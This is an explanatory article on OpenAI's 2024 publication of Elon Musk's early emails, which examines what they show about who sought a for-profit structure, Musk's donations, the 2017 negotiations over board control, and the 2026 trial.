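# OpenAI's publication of Elon Musk's emails and the dispute over who wanted a for-profit

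## What did OpenAI publish, and why?

In March and December 2024 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published private emails and text messages from its early years. Most were to or from Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015, left its board in 2018 and sued it in 2024 for abandoning its nonprofit mission. OpenAI answered that Musk had also wanted a for-profit, with himself in control. A jury rejected Musk's claims in May 2026, but *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the jurors found only that he had sued too late. They did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its original structure. The verdict therefore does not settle who wanted a for-profit, and the emails are still among the best evidence on that question.

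### The founding and the legal forms

In a court motion, OpenAI (2025) named Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Musk as its founders. Altman ran the startup accelerator Y Combinator (YC), Brockman had been chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, and Sutskever was a research scientist at Google. Altman and Musk became co-chairs.

The plan began with a worry about Google, which had bought the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop advanced AI, and that it would be better if someone other than Google did it first. He proposed a structure in which the technology "belongs to the world via some sort of nonprofit" while the staff earned startup-like pay. When OpenAI (2015) announced itself that December, it explained that it was a nonprofit because a laboratory "unconstrained by a need to generate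 financial return" could aim to benefit everyone rather than shareholders. Its certificate of incorporation irrevocably dedicated its property to that purpose and ruled out private gain.

A nonprofit of this kind has no owners and may not pay its surplus to private parties. An ordinary US company, or C corp, belongs to shareholders, who can receive its profits. A public benefit corporation (PBC) also has shareholders and can pay them, but its charter names a public purpose to pursue alongside their returns. In their emails and notes, the founders loosely call a PBC a "B-corp".

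OpenAI devised the capped-profit structure itself. In March 2019 it set up a for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, under the control of the nonprofit's board, and limited what investors could earn from it (OpenAI, 2019). The first investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could take out up to $1 billion. Anything beyond that went to the nonprofit. Only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

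These differences matter for the dispute because a founder who "wanted a for-profit" might have wanted to replace the charity with a company, put a company beside it, or put one underneath it. The three arrangements differ in who owns the technology and who can overrule whom.

### The March 2024 post

Musk filed the first lawsuit in a San Francisco state court on 29 February 2024. In *Complaint*, Musk (2024) alleged that he had a "Founding Agreement" with Altman and Brockman, under which the laboratory would be a nonprofit developing artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI able to do most intellectual work that people can do) for the benefit of humanity. The laboratory would also be open-source, with exceptions for safety but not for commercial secrecy. Musk argued that by keeping the design of its GPT-4 model secret, OpenAI had in effect become a closed-source subsidiary of Microsoft.

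Five days later, on 5 March, OpenAI (2024) replied with a blog post, *OpenAI and Elon Musk*. Its signatories were Brockman, Sutskever, Altman and two other founding members of the research team, John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba. Altman and Brockman were defendants in the suit. The five wrote that AGI would take billions of dollars a year, far more than they thought a nonprofit could raise, and that "we and Elon recognized a for-profit entity would be necessary". They supported the post with four email exchanges, printed as numbered notes.

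The four exchanges date from November 2015, January 2016, February 2018 and December 2018. None comes from the autumn of 2017, when the founders negotiated over a for-profit. The March post claimed that Musk had then wanted majority equity, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive, but readers had only the signatories' word for this. Metz and Ghaffary (2024), reporting for Bloomberg, wrote that OpenAI had used Musk's own emails to show that he backed its plans to become a for-profit business. This slightly overstates what the emails show. In them Musk insisted on billions in funding and favoured attaching OpenAI to Tesla, his car company, which is not quite the same as backing the for-profit that OpenAI later built.

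The other two exchanges do not concern the for-profit. In one, Brockman and Altman had planned to raise $100 million. Musk wrote in November 2015 that this figure would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending, and urged them to announce $1 billion, adding, "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide." According to the March post, the nonprofit eventually received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. OpenAI made this comparison to answer Musk's complaint, in which he took credit for most of OpenAI's early funding and for its existence.

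The last exchange, from January 2016, is about openness. Someone whose name is redacted had warned Musk that open-sourcing AI might make the world less safe, and Musk forwarded the warning to the others. Sutskever replied that the danger was real if AI were to improve very suddenly, because someone unscrupulous with enough hardware could use published work to build an unsafe version. He wrote that it would make sense to be less open as AI came closer. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but "it's totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

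OpenAI took this as proof that Musk never understood the mission to require open-sourcing AGI. The email is strong evidence on that narrow point. It is weaker evidence against the complaint, because Sutskever's reason for becoming less open was safety, and Musk's version of the founding agreement already made room for safety. Musk objected to secrecy for commercial gain, which does not come up in the exchange. In the body of the post, OpenAI also cut the quotation before a parenthesis in which Sutskever wrote that sharing everything was definitely the right strategy in the short and perhaps medium term "for recruitment purposes".

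### How much did Musk give?

Reported figures for Musk's contributions range from $38 million to $100 million. OpenAI's 2015 founding announcement attributed a $1 billion pledge to nine donors together, among them Altman, Brockman, the investor Peter Thiel and Amazon's cloud business, and said the laboratory expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of it in the next few years. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* instead says the nonprofit announced that Musk would eventually give as much as $1 billion. Musk's personal promise to make up any shortfall was in the private email, not the announcement.

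Musk said in the complaint that he gave OpenAI more than $44 million between 2016 and September 2020: over $15 million in 2016, nearly $20 million in 2017, and about $3.5 million in each of the next two years. He put the total at $44.6 million in his second lawsuit, according to Fortune (2024), and his lawyer has put it at about $45 million, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI's "less than $45M" appears to be the same number rounded up.

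By 2026 the usual figure for Musk's contributions was about $38 million. A January 2026 court order, reproduced by FindLaw, gives that figure, and OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt put it to Musk at the trial. According to the order, the total includes donations of $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017 and $12.7 million for office rent from September 2016 to September 2020. Without the rent, about $25 million remains, or five quarterly payments. That agrees with the Courthouse News report on the testimony of Musk's money manager, Jared Birchall, which says the quarterly payments lasted about a year.

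The rent comes to a little over $3 million a year, close to what Musk claimed for each of 2018 and 2019. So the two counts probably match for those years, and the missing $6 million or so dates from 2016 and 2017. It is unclear what made up that amount. It could be gifts in kind, such as the Teslas Musk gave to several early employees, but that is a guess.

OpenAI's total contributions offer a rough check on the two counts. According to OpenAI's motion, its tax filings record about $133.2 million in contributions from 2016 to 2020. If other donors gave more than $90 million of that, Musk gave at most about $43 million, which favours the lower count unless the March post included later gifts. Either count puts Musk's share over those five years between 28 and 34 percent. That is well short of a majority, but Musk claimed to have given most of the money only in the "first several years", which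 might be true of the earliest ones.

Musk himself gave the $100 million figure in a 2023 post on X. When asked about it in April 2026, he said that his reputation also had value and that his money and intangible contributions together came to more than $100 million (Ruwitch 2026, NPR). Nobody has documented cash gifts on that scale.

### The December 2024 post

Musk dropped the state lawsuit in June 2024, filed a new one in federal court in August and amended it in November. Meanwhile, OpenAI was preparing to change its structure again. *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, 2026) describes the plans, which would have affected the nonprofit's control and the caps on returns. Critics called on the attorneys general of California and Delaware to step in. Musk asked the federal court to block the change, but the judge refused in March 2025.

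OpenAI answered that request on 13 December with *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024). It complained that Musk, now the owner of a competitor, xAI, was "asking the court to stop us from effectively pursuing our mission". OpenAI was blunter than in March, when it had said that the founders and Musk together recognised the need for a for-profit. It now wrote that Musk "not only wanted, but actually created, a for-profit" in 2017, and left when the others refused him majority equity and full control.

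The post also includes much more evidence than the March post. It is a timeline of twelve dated entries from November 2015 to March 2023, with most of the emails printed at length below OpenAI's summaries. It opens with a message in which Musk, weeks before the launch, questioned the nonprofit and suggested "a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit". It also has text messages between Brockman and Shivon Zilis, who acted as a liaison between Musk and OpenAI, and the registration of a PBC named Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc., dated 15 September 2017. Most importantly, it has emails from the 2017 negotiations, for which the March post included no documents.

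### What the posts leave out

Both posts come from one party to a lawsuit. OpenAI chose the documents, decided what to black out and wrote the headings, which are sometimes misleading on their own. According to one heading in the December timeline, Musk said that OpenAI faced "certain failure" unless it became part of Tesla. The email beneath it, from 31 January 2018, contains that phrase, but Musk then named two ways to avoid this, a major expansion of OpenAI and a major expansion of Tesla's AI work, "perhaps both simultaneously". He narrowed this to Tesla alone in an email the next day. OpenAI had quoted that second email in March but left it out in December.

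OpenAI's wording about control also changed. In March it wrote that Musk had wanted "initial board control" in the 2017 talks, but in the December heading it wrote "absolute control". In the email that OpenAI published, Musk wrote "initial control" and said this would change quickly. Sutskever and Brockman used the phrase "absolute control" to describe the danger when they objected.

The redactions are harder to assess. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hits back at Elon Musk, saying he supported its for-profit ambitions* (2024) noted that OpenAI had partly blacked out the March emails. In the December post, black bars cover names and whole passages without explanation. One long bar directly follows Brockman's July 2017 plan to move from a research nonprofit to a for-profit in 2018, where reasons or conditions might have appeared. The hidden text may be trivial or confidential, but readers cannot tell.

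Musk also attached a set of emails to court papers in November 2024, a month before OpenAI's second post, and readers soon combined them online with OpenAI's emails in a single chronological thread. Musk's exhibits add detail about the founding, including Altman's first proposals of 2015 and a 2016 computing deal with Microsoft whose publicity terms made Musk "feel nauseous". They also cover the days after the 2017 talks collapsed. On 22 September Zilis told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever wanted to continue with the nonprofit, and knew they would have to guarantee that they would not go off and do something else. Later that day she told him that Altman was also happy to keep it. OpenAI's timeline includes none of this except a one-line email in which Altman professed enthusiasm for the nonprofit structure.

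OpenAI's post gives that email from Altman the same time stamp as Musk's angry message breaking off the talks, 2:17 p.m. on 20 September, as if Altman had answered at once. The court exhibits date it to the next morning.

Some of the exhibits work against Musk, because they make it hard for him to claim that the capped-profit structure came as a surprise. In March and April 2018 Zilis kept him updated on Altman's plan for an investment with a capped return, and in March 2019 Altman sent him a draft of the OpenAI LP announcement.

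## What did Musk ask for in 2017 and 2018?

In September 2017 Musk asked for a for-profit version of OpenAI in which he would appoint most of the first board. By February 2018 he had dropped that idea and thought OpenAI's only hope was to attach itself to Tesla. His own emails document both positions. The evidence that he also insisted on a majority of the shares comes mainly from someone else's message, and the claim that he wanted $80 billion for a city on Mars comes from OpenAI's recollection of a call.

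### Early doubts about the nonprofit

In November 2015 Altman planned a nonprofit called YC AI that would pay its researchers a salary and give them stock in Y Combinator. Musk replied on 20 November that combining the two "muddies the alignment of incentives" and that a C corp with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better. He didn't mention raising capital, which became the main argument for a for-profit two years later.

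Musk also argued for a pure charity that month. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes an email in which he proposed an "independent, pure play 501c3", a tax-exempt US charity, whose surplus would go into its cash reserves. The Verge doesn't give the day, but the email probably came after the C corp suggestion, because Musk opened it by praising a call with Brockman, and Brockman wrote to him on 22 November about a call they had just had. If so, Musk questioned the nonprofit and then settled on it within days.

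A year later, in December 2016, Musk wrote privately to colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that DeepMind was moving very fast and that making OpenAI a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move", because people at OpenAI felt less urgency. This is the earliest sign in the trial exhibits that he regretted the choice, and it came before the other founders had talked to him about the cost of computing.

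### The cost of computing

In June 2017, Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI needed ten times as many GPUs, the chips used to train AI systems, within one or two months. Musk answered that they should find the least expensive way to make sure computing power was "not a constraint". On 12 July, Sutskever sent a longer plan for OpenAI to grow from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible and from 55 employees to 200 by January 2020. He thought AGI could ultimately be built with less than $10 billion in hardware.

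OpenAI slightly exaggerates these estimates in its posts. In its December 2024 timeline, it says the founders realised in "early 2017" that they would need billions, but the emails it prints in support are from June and July. In March 2024 it had said they would need billions of dollars a year, but Sutskever's $10 billion was a ceiling for the hardware as a whole. He expected the new GPUs to cost at most $17 million to $18 million over the next year, including running costs. Musk was then giving $5 million a quarter, so a charity could have paid for that, and the case for a for-profit depended on later costs.

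Musk met Brockman and Sutskever the next day. They discussed merging OpenAI with Cerebras, a start-up designing AI chips, and then OpenAI's structure. That evening Brockman texted Zilis that Musk thought the nonprofit had definitely been right early on but "may not be the right one now", and that he and Sutskever agreed. Brockman also wrote that Musk was about to ask someone for a donation, so Musk was still seeking charitable funding at that point.

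On 21 July Musk forwarded an article about China's AI ambitions and called it "maybe another reason to change course". Brockman replied with a three-stage plan: a research nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit making both AI and hardware from 2018, and a government project at some later date. Musk didn't object, and said he had a "tentative game plan" of his own. On 11 August, after OpenAI's software beat top professionals at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2, he wrote: "Time to make the next step for OpenAI. This is the triggering event."

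OpenAI printed these messages under the heading "We and Elon agreed that a for-profit was the next step". That is a fair reading, but Musk did not use the word "for-profit" in any of them and was not explicit about the idea until September.

### Equity, the CEO job and Mars

The negotiations were tense by late August. Birchall, Musk's money manager, told him he had "held off" on the usual $5 million donation and asked whether to keep withholding it, and Musk said yes. The exchange supports OpenAI's March 2024 claim that Musk withheld funding during the talks.

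On 28 August Zilis sent Musk notes of a conversation with Brockman and Sutskever. They would accept Musk having more control if he spent more time on the company, but not if he spent less. Their one fixed condition was an "ironclad agreement" that no one person would have absolute control of AGI. Musk could have control for the first two or three years, but after that power had to be spread out, whatever had happened to the other founders. Musk replied seven minutes later that this was "very annoying" and that Zilis should encourage them to go and start a company.

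Still, the talks went on. According to OpenAI, Zilis wrote to Brockman on 4 September that Musk "sounded fairly non-negotiable on his equity being between 50-60" percent. This is a second-hand report of how Musk sounded, but OpenAI is probably right that Zilis wrote it. Another message in the exchange, apparently by the same person, mentions "your overrule provision", an idea that Zilis had noted down from Brockman and Sutskever a week earlier.

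A table of shareholdings from the same month complicates the word "demanded" in OpenAI's heading, because Brockman and Sutskever had themselves proposed a majority for Musk. Birchall sent the table to Musk as a tidier version of the one "that Ilya and Greg are proposing". It gave Musk 51.20 percent, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever 11.01 percent each, and everyone else almost 16 percent. Brockman and Sutskever may have proposed a Musk majority because they knew he would accept nothing less. They also seem to have bargained for larger stakes of their own. In August Zilis had thought they would settle for stakes a little above a tenth of Musk's, and the table gave each of them more than a fifth of his. When the two proposed a table to Musk directly, in an email that also discussed how much each founder could invest, he told them they were "pushing too hard".

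The $80 billion figure is harder to check. In December 2024 OpenAI recalled a call on which Musk said that he didn't care about equity personally and just needed to accumulate that sum for a city on Mars. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) repeats the figure but omits the remark about not caring, and instead reports Musk saying that he "needed and deserved" majority equity. The two versions are compatible, but the later one is less flattering to him. For a 51.2 percent stake to be worth $80 billion, the company would have had to be worth about $156 billion.

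There is better evidence that Musk wanted to be chief executive. OpenAI only asserts this in its post, but Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk on 20 September recalling that he had said he hated being a CEO but needed the title so that everyone would know who was in charge. Musk did not dispute this in his reply.

In a September text to Zilis and others, Musk wrote that it was time to set up "the OpenAI B Corp, as I promised Greg and Ilya", and added that he had still not heard from Altman. OpenAI says he then had Birchall set up Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc., the public benefit corporation registered on 15 September. This is strong evidence that Musk wanted a for-profit at that point. But the words "as I promised" suggest that he was carrying out a plan he shared with Brockman and Sutskever, which OpenAI's phrase "Elon created" leaves out.

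### Who would have controlled the board?

The proposal in the 4 September exchange with Brockman was that Musk would always have three board seats or a quarter of them, whichever was more, and that "all the power rests with the board". Board seats therefore mattered at least as much as shares. Sutskever suggested three seats for Musk and one each for himself, Brockman and Altman. Musk and the other three founders could then have deadlocked, three votes to three.

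Musk replied "Sounds good" at 12:40 a.m. on 13 September, but he wanted the right to appoint four directors, which would give him four of seven votes. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He expected the board to grow to 12 members and probably 16 as big investors and independent experts joined. At 16, his four seats would be a quarter of the board, which he called his minimum comfort level. He and the other founders would hold seven seats in total.

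Musk also asked that all but one of the existing directors have to agree before a director could be added or removed. The table shows how these terms work for boards of different sizes.

| Directors | Musk's four seats | Musk's four and the founders' three | Votes needed to add a director |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 57% | 100% | 6 |
| 8 | 50% | 88% | 7 |
| 12 | 33% | 58% | 11 |
| 16 | 25% | 44% | 15 |

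Musk would have lost his outright majority as soon as an eighth director joined, so his claim that control would change quickly is right if the board grew as he described. But the rule let any two directors block a new one, so Musk's four appointees could have kept the board at seven for as long as he liked. Two of the other founders could also have blocked a new director, but they had no reason to, since they were outvoted on a board of seven.

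This is an inference from the terms, and Musk did not write that he meant to use them this way. He wrote that he didn't expect to fill his four seats immediately, that boards of good people almost never fight over a single vote, and that he and the founders should probably lose if everyone they had invited was against them. He also wrote that he was "super tired" and asked whether the terms seemed reasonable, so this was a rough offer. Bloomberg Government reported that he later told the jury he had intended his majority interest to dilute quickly. But the email gave no date for his control to end, and a guaranteed end was the one thing Brockman and Sutskever had called non-negotiable in August.

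### "Honest Thoughts"

A week later, on the afternoon of 20 September, they raised the problem themselves in an email that Sutskever sent to Musk and Altman, signed by himself and Brockman, with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that they had been about to make their final commitment the day before when they realised they had made a mistake. They had kept quiet about several concerns because they were afraid of losing Musk and Altman as partners.

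Their main objection was that the proposed structure gave Musk a way to end up with "unilateral absolute control" of the final AGI, even though he had told them he did not want it. The negotiation had shown them how much control mattered to him, and they feared he would decide to keep it once the company made real progress. Musk had apparently told them that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed, because a company close to AGI would matter far more than any individual who left. Musk feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship". They shared that fear, and thought it a bad idea to create a company in which Musk "could become a dictator" if he chose to, especially when another structure could avoid the danger.

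This is a strong argument, and it doesn't depend on Musk having bad motives. Brockman and Sutskever objected to one person's power over the company, not to a for-profit. They still wrote about "the company that we'll create", and offered to give up their equity and make themselves easy to fire if that would keep Musk on board.

They had doubts about Altman too. They credited him with being a counterweight to Musk and holding firm on control when they were ready to ignore the question. But they did not understand why the CEO title mattered so much to him, and noted that his stated reasons had changed. They asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. They also admitted that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had kept them from pressing Musk on control.

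OpenAI's heading for this episode, "We rejected Elon's terms", oversimplifies what happened. Brockman and Sutskever objected to the terms by email, but they also asked for all four founders to meet that day and work through the problem. Musk ended the talks nine minutes after the email arrived. "Guys, I've had enough," he wrote. They could go and do something on their own or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying. Otherwise he was "just being a fool" paying for them to create a start-up. In a second message he added that this was not an ultimatum to accept the earlier terms, which were "no longer on the table".

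Musk's reply is the best evidence for his side from these months. Given a choice between a for-profit run by the others and a nonprofit, he told them to keep the nonprofit. But he had been planning a for-profit until that afternoon and had formed a company five days earlier. The reply shows that he did not want to fund a start-up for them, but not that he objected to a for-profit in principle.

### From the nonprofit to Tesla

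Most of what is known about the next step comes from OpenAI's 2026 account. According to that account, Zilis told Brockman and Sutskever in early October that they could "commit" to the nonprofit by accepting two more board seats for Musk and promising not to quit for a time and not to recruit colleagues away. They never agreed. When they asked whether a B-corp with Musk was still possible, Zilis reportedly said it might be, but not for six to nine months. If that is accurate, Musk had postponed the for-profit rather than ruled it out. He was also still interested in control, since even the nonprofit plan gave him extra seats.

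According to the same account, Musk said a few weeks later that it was a "happy accident" the for-profit had fallen through, because it could never have raised enough money. He then began arguing for merging OpenAI into Tesla. OpenAI had recalled in its December 2024 post that the offer was for an immediate budget of $1 billion that would grow exponentially.

The others looked for money elsewhere. One idea was an initial coin offering (ICO), the sale of newly created digital tokens to the public. OpenAI says that in mid-January 2018 Musk agreed to an ICO that would raise $10 billion through a for-profit subsidiary, and told the founders they had solved their long-term funding problem. The surviving emails neither confirm nor contradict this. On 21 January Altman told Musk that members of the safety team had many concerns about the ICO and that he wanted to consult the whole staff. Musk answered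 "Absolutely", which may refer only to the consultation.

By 31 January Musk opposed the ICO, writing that it would result in a "massive loss of credibility" for OpenAI. Brockman replied that he and his colleagues had been moving toward the same view, so neither side can blame the other for abandoning the idea.

Musk's comments on the ICO come from the "certain failure" email, which OpenAI put under a heading that mentions only Tesla. The email's alternative to Tesla was a major expansion of OpenAI, for which Musk wanted far more donations and some highly credible new board members. So that day he could still imagine an OpenAI funded by donations. Brockman's reply that evening also complicates any simple account of who wanted a for-profit. He reported a "very large appetite" among potential backers for investing rather than donating, but he also wrote that OpenAI should "try our best to remain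 a non-profit", because its duty was to humanity.

The case for Tesla alone came from Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher whom Musk had hired away in June 2017 to lead Tesla's computer vision work. On 31 January 2018, Karpathy sent Musk a chart of the papers submitted to a leading AI conference, in which Google was far ahead with 83. Musk asked him what he thought made sense, and Karpathy replied just before midnight. OpenAI quoted his reply in March 2024 but described it only as "an email" that Musk had forwarded.

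Karpathy argued that OpenAI was burning cash and could not raise enough money to compete with Google, and that if it kept publishing its research, it might even help Google for free. He considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit, which would probably attract a lot of investment. But he thought that building a product would take attention away from research and that investors might push in the wrong directions. He preferred to attach OpenAI to Tesla, which would serve as its "cash cow". Under his plan, OpenAI would help Tesla build a fully self-driving car within two or three years, and the resulting sales would pay for AI research.

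Musk forwarded this to Brockman and Sutskever before four in the morning, calling it "exactly right". He wrote that Tesla was "the only path that could even hope to hold a candle to Google", though he thought the chance of success was small. This supports OpenAI's claim about Tesla much better than the email under its heading does. It also shows Musk endorsing an argument against an independent for-profit. But he was not defending the nonprofit, since Tesla was not even a PBC. Brockman and Sutskever had already warned in "Honest Thoughts" that Tesla's duty to maximise shareholder returns did not fit OpenAI's mission.

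### Musk's departure

The team did not want to work at Tesla, according to OpenAI, and no merger took place. Musk said goodbye to the staff at a meeting on 20 February 2018. OpenAI recalls him saying that it should pursue the path it saw to raising billions a year, and that he would work on advanced AI at Tesla. OpenAI (2025) said in its court motion that his resignation from the board took effect on 21 February, but on 25 March Zilis reminded him that he was "still technically on the board" and suggested a one-line resignation backdated to 20 February.

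In its March 2024 post, OpenAI said Musk left because he gave it zero chance of success. But he sent the email containing that figure on 26 December 2018, ten months after he left. In it, he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant next to DeepMind and Google at "0%. Not 1%" unless there was a dramatic change in "execution and resources". He wrote that raising several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." He ended by saying he really hoped he was wrong.

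OpenAI uses this email to show that Musk knew how much money it needed, and the email proves this. It is much weaker evidence that he favoured a for-profit, because Musk named an amount and a deadline but did not say, in the text OpenAI published, whether the billions should come from donors, investors or a parent company.

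## What did Musk answer, and what did the other founders want?

Musk does not deny that he discussed a for-profit in 2017. He says he never agreed to the one OpenAI built, which he thinks has displaced the charity. He also says his co-founders assured him they would keep the nonprofit while privately planning to leave it, and Brockman's journal gives some support to this second claim. It is less clear that Musk's view of for-profits in 2017 was the one he described in court.

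Musk first replied to OpenAI's March 2024 post by writing on X, "Change your name to ClosedAI and I will drop the lawsuit", NDTV reported. He also posted a picture of Altman with a visitor's badge edited to read "ClosedAI". InformationWeek's *OpenAI Claps Back at Musk Lawsuit, Releases Private Emails* noted that he did not address the emails.

Musk made his real case in court. In *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies*, filed three weeks before the trial, Musk (2026) described the wrong as the "subordination of a public charity" to private interests. On this view, a charity may own a company as long as the charity comes first. Musk asked the court to unwind OpenAI's conversion and to hold the nonprofit "and any for-profit subsidiary" to the founding commitments. The second request would make little sense if he objected to every subsidiary. He wanted any money recovered to go to the charity.

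### What kind of for-profit would Musk accept?

Musk testified from 28 to 30 April 2026. Quartz (2026) reported that Musk said he could accept a small company under the charity, provided that "the tail didn't wag the dog". According to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk accuses OpenAI's leaders of 'looting the nonprofit' in court testimony* (2026), he also said that the company had to serve the nonprofit and cap investors' profits. When OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, reminded him of this the next day, Musk replied that it "depends on how high the cap is". Fortune (2026) reported him saying that with a "super high" cap, OpenAI was really a for-profit.

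Savitt presented this as a change of story, and it was, but the new version is more sensible, because a cap that investors will never reach does not limit their returns. According to the judge's January 2026 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, investors in OpenAI LP could take more than $250 billion before the nonprofit received a share. Microsoft could redeem up to $20 billion on the $1 billion it invested in 2019, and up to $60 billion on the $10 billion it invested in 2023. The $60 billion limit was to rise by 20 percent a year from January 2025, which would double it about every four years.

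Musk also complained that the for-profit had taken "the super majority of the value of the nonprofit", according to Reuters' *Musk testifies he did not read 'fine print'* (2026). The nonprofit received about 26 percent of the new public benefit corporation in October 2025, so other shareholders do own most of it. OpenAI prefers to cite the value of the nonprofit's stake, which it put at about $130 billion in January 2026.

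The size of OpenAI's for-profit doesn't by itself show whether it controls the nonprofit. Daniel Hemel, a tax lawyer and one of OpenAI's experts, testified that 92 of the 100 largest US charities have for-profit subsidiaries, Local News Matters reported. He cited a Pennsylvania trust that runs a school for poor children and owns the much larger candy company Hershey. He also said that OpenAI's nonprofit had more control over its company than most of the charities he examined had over theirs. Musk's expert, David Schizer, had testified that OpenAI's governance was out of line with nonprofit custom.

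As the trial began, Fortune (2026) quoted an outside commentator, Brunson, who found it hard to see how Musk was defrauded unless the others had explicitly promised never to create a for-profit subsidiary. Musk's April filing alleges a slightly different explicit promise, that OpenAI would never operate for private profit.

Musk's own plan from September 2017 is a useful comparison, because it dates from when he expected to be in charge.

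| | Musk's plan, 2017 | OpenAI LP, 2019 | OpenAI's PBC, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the company | A board with four of its first seven members chosen by Musk | The nonprofit's board | The nonprofit |
| What the nonprofit has | Existence "in some form" | Control, and all returns above the caps | Control, and about 26% of the shares |
| Limit on investors' returns | None mentioned | 100 times the investment in the first round | None |

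Musk's plan protected the nonprofit less than either of the structures OpenAI later built, but this doesn't show that he consented to them. His soundest argument is that someone can propose a company on certain terms, withdraw the proposal, and still object when others use his donations to build a different one. Yet in the published emails and call notes from 2017, he never asked for the nonprofit to control the company, though at the trial he treated the charity's primacy as the whole point.

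### Why did he want control?

Musk told the jury he had felt entitled to "initial control" and the largest shareholding because he had provided much of OpenAI's early funding, Michigan Public reported. This is hard to reconcile with his complaint that the others should not "get rich" from a nonprofit he paid for. The same principle would rule out giving a donor a majority of the shares in return for his gifts. However, he expected to supply most of the money in the new company's first investment round, so he would have paid for at least some of his stake. He also turned down equity that Altman later offered him, and said in court that the offer "felt like a bribe".

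Musk repeatedly testified that his majority would have shrunk as investors joined. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* that he compared it to his stake in Tesla, which fell from a majority to around 15 percent. The comparison is not very reassuring, since Musk still runs Tesla. His email of September 2017 is better evidence for him. In it, he expected his initial control to "change quickly" and his share of the board to fall to about a quarter. OpenAI replied that there were no assurances he would eventually give up his board majority. Musk did forecast in the email that he would, but he set no deadline.

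The other founders described his motives less kindly. In *The truth Elon left out*, its post of 16 January 2026, OpenAI recalled him saying that he needed full control because he had been "burned" by not having it in the past. It also said he surprised them, when they discussed succession, by talking about his children controlling AGI. Altman went a little further, testifying that Musk wanted control to pass to his children after his death, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The claim is plausible, given how much Musk cared about control, but it rests on his opponents' memory. OpenAI printed no note of the conversation, and Musk's lawyers spent much of Altman's cross-examination attacking his honesty.

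Brockman testified that Musk stormed out in 2017 when the others refused him absolute control. "I actually thought he was going to hit me," Brockman said, according to TechCentral.ie's *Musk 'was going to hit me,' OpenAI executive says at trial* (2026).

OpenAI also argued that Musk had never treated it as an independent charity. It said that in early 2017 he asked for a team to help fix Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and that Brockman, Sutskever, Karpathy and their colleague Scott Gray spent significant time on it. If that is accurate, a charity's staff were working for Tesla months before the negotiations over a for-profit.

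### One phone call, quoted twice

Notes of a September 2017 call between Musk, Brockman and Sutskever show that both sides used the record selectively. Musk's lawyers wrote in a January 2026 court filing, as reproduced by OpenAI, that he had insisted OpenAI remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor". In the notes, Musk asked how to get from a nonprofit to "something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor and is B-corp or C-corp".

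The filing left out the B-corp and the C-corp. It also replaced a sentence about changing OpenAI with one about OpenAI remaining as it was, which is nearly the opposite. The judge's order repeats the misreading, stating that Musk insisted throughout the discussions that OpenAI remain a "philanthropic endeavor".

OpenAI restored the missing words but overstated their meaning, writing that Musk had agreed to "the exact structure OpenAI has today", with both a nonprofit and a for-profit. Musk said only that he would not shut down the nonprofit and that it should still exist in some form. He did not say the nonprofit would control the company, as it now does. Sutskever raised the idea of keeping the nonprofit alongside a C corp, but found it less appealing because the C corp would not be "beholden" to anything. He preferred a new entity bound to the mission, and Musk agreed.

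In its commentary, OpenAI also credits Sutskever with linking the company to the mission. Yet Musk had already called for something philanthropic and said it was "absolutely vital" not to lose the moral high ground. Musk also said he had never heard of a B-corp until Altman brought it up, a remark OpenAI doesn't comment on. If Musk was right, Altman introduced the legal form of the company that Musk registered later that month.

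### What did the others tell him?

In his last email of the September talks, Musk told the others to either leave or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit". The next morning Altman replied, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Fortune (2025) reported that Musk used both emails in court as evidence that he had opposed abandoning the original structure.

Altman may well have meant it. On 22 September Zilis told Musk that Altman saw a definite path to tens of millions of dollars in donations. Altman had also told her that "Holden", presumably Holden Karnofsky of the foundation Open Philanthropy, was annoyed by the move to a for-profit and might give more if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. Altman suggested $100 million. He was also happy that almost all the staff now knew the for-profit was off.

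The evidence that Brockman made a promise is weaker. The order describes him assuring Musk, through an email to Zilis, that he wanted to continue with the nonprofit. In the exhibits, those words appear in an email from Zilis to Musk, so they are her report of what Brockman and Sutskever had said.

Musk asked for something firmer in October, proposing that they "commit" to the nonprofit on his terms. OpenAI says Brockman and Sutskever considered this but never agreed, because they doubted the nonprofit could raise enough money and because Musk would have been free to start a competitor. The request helps OpenAI's case, since Musk would hardly have asked for a commitment in October if he believed he had received one in September.

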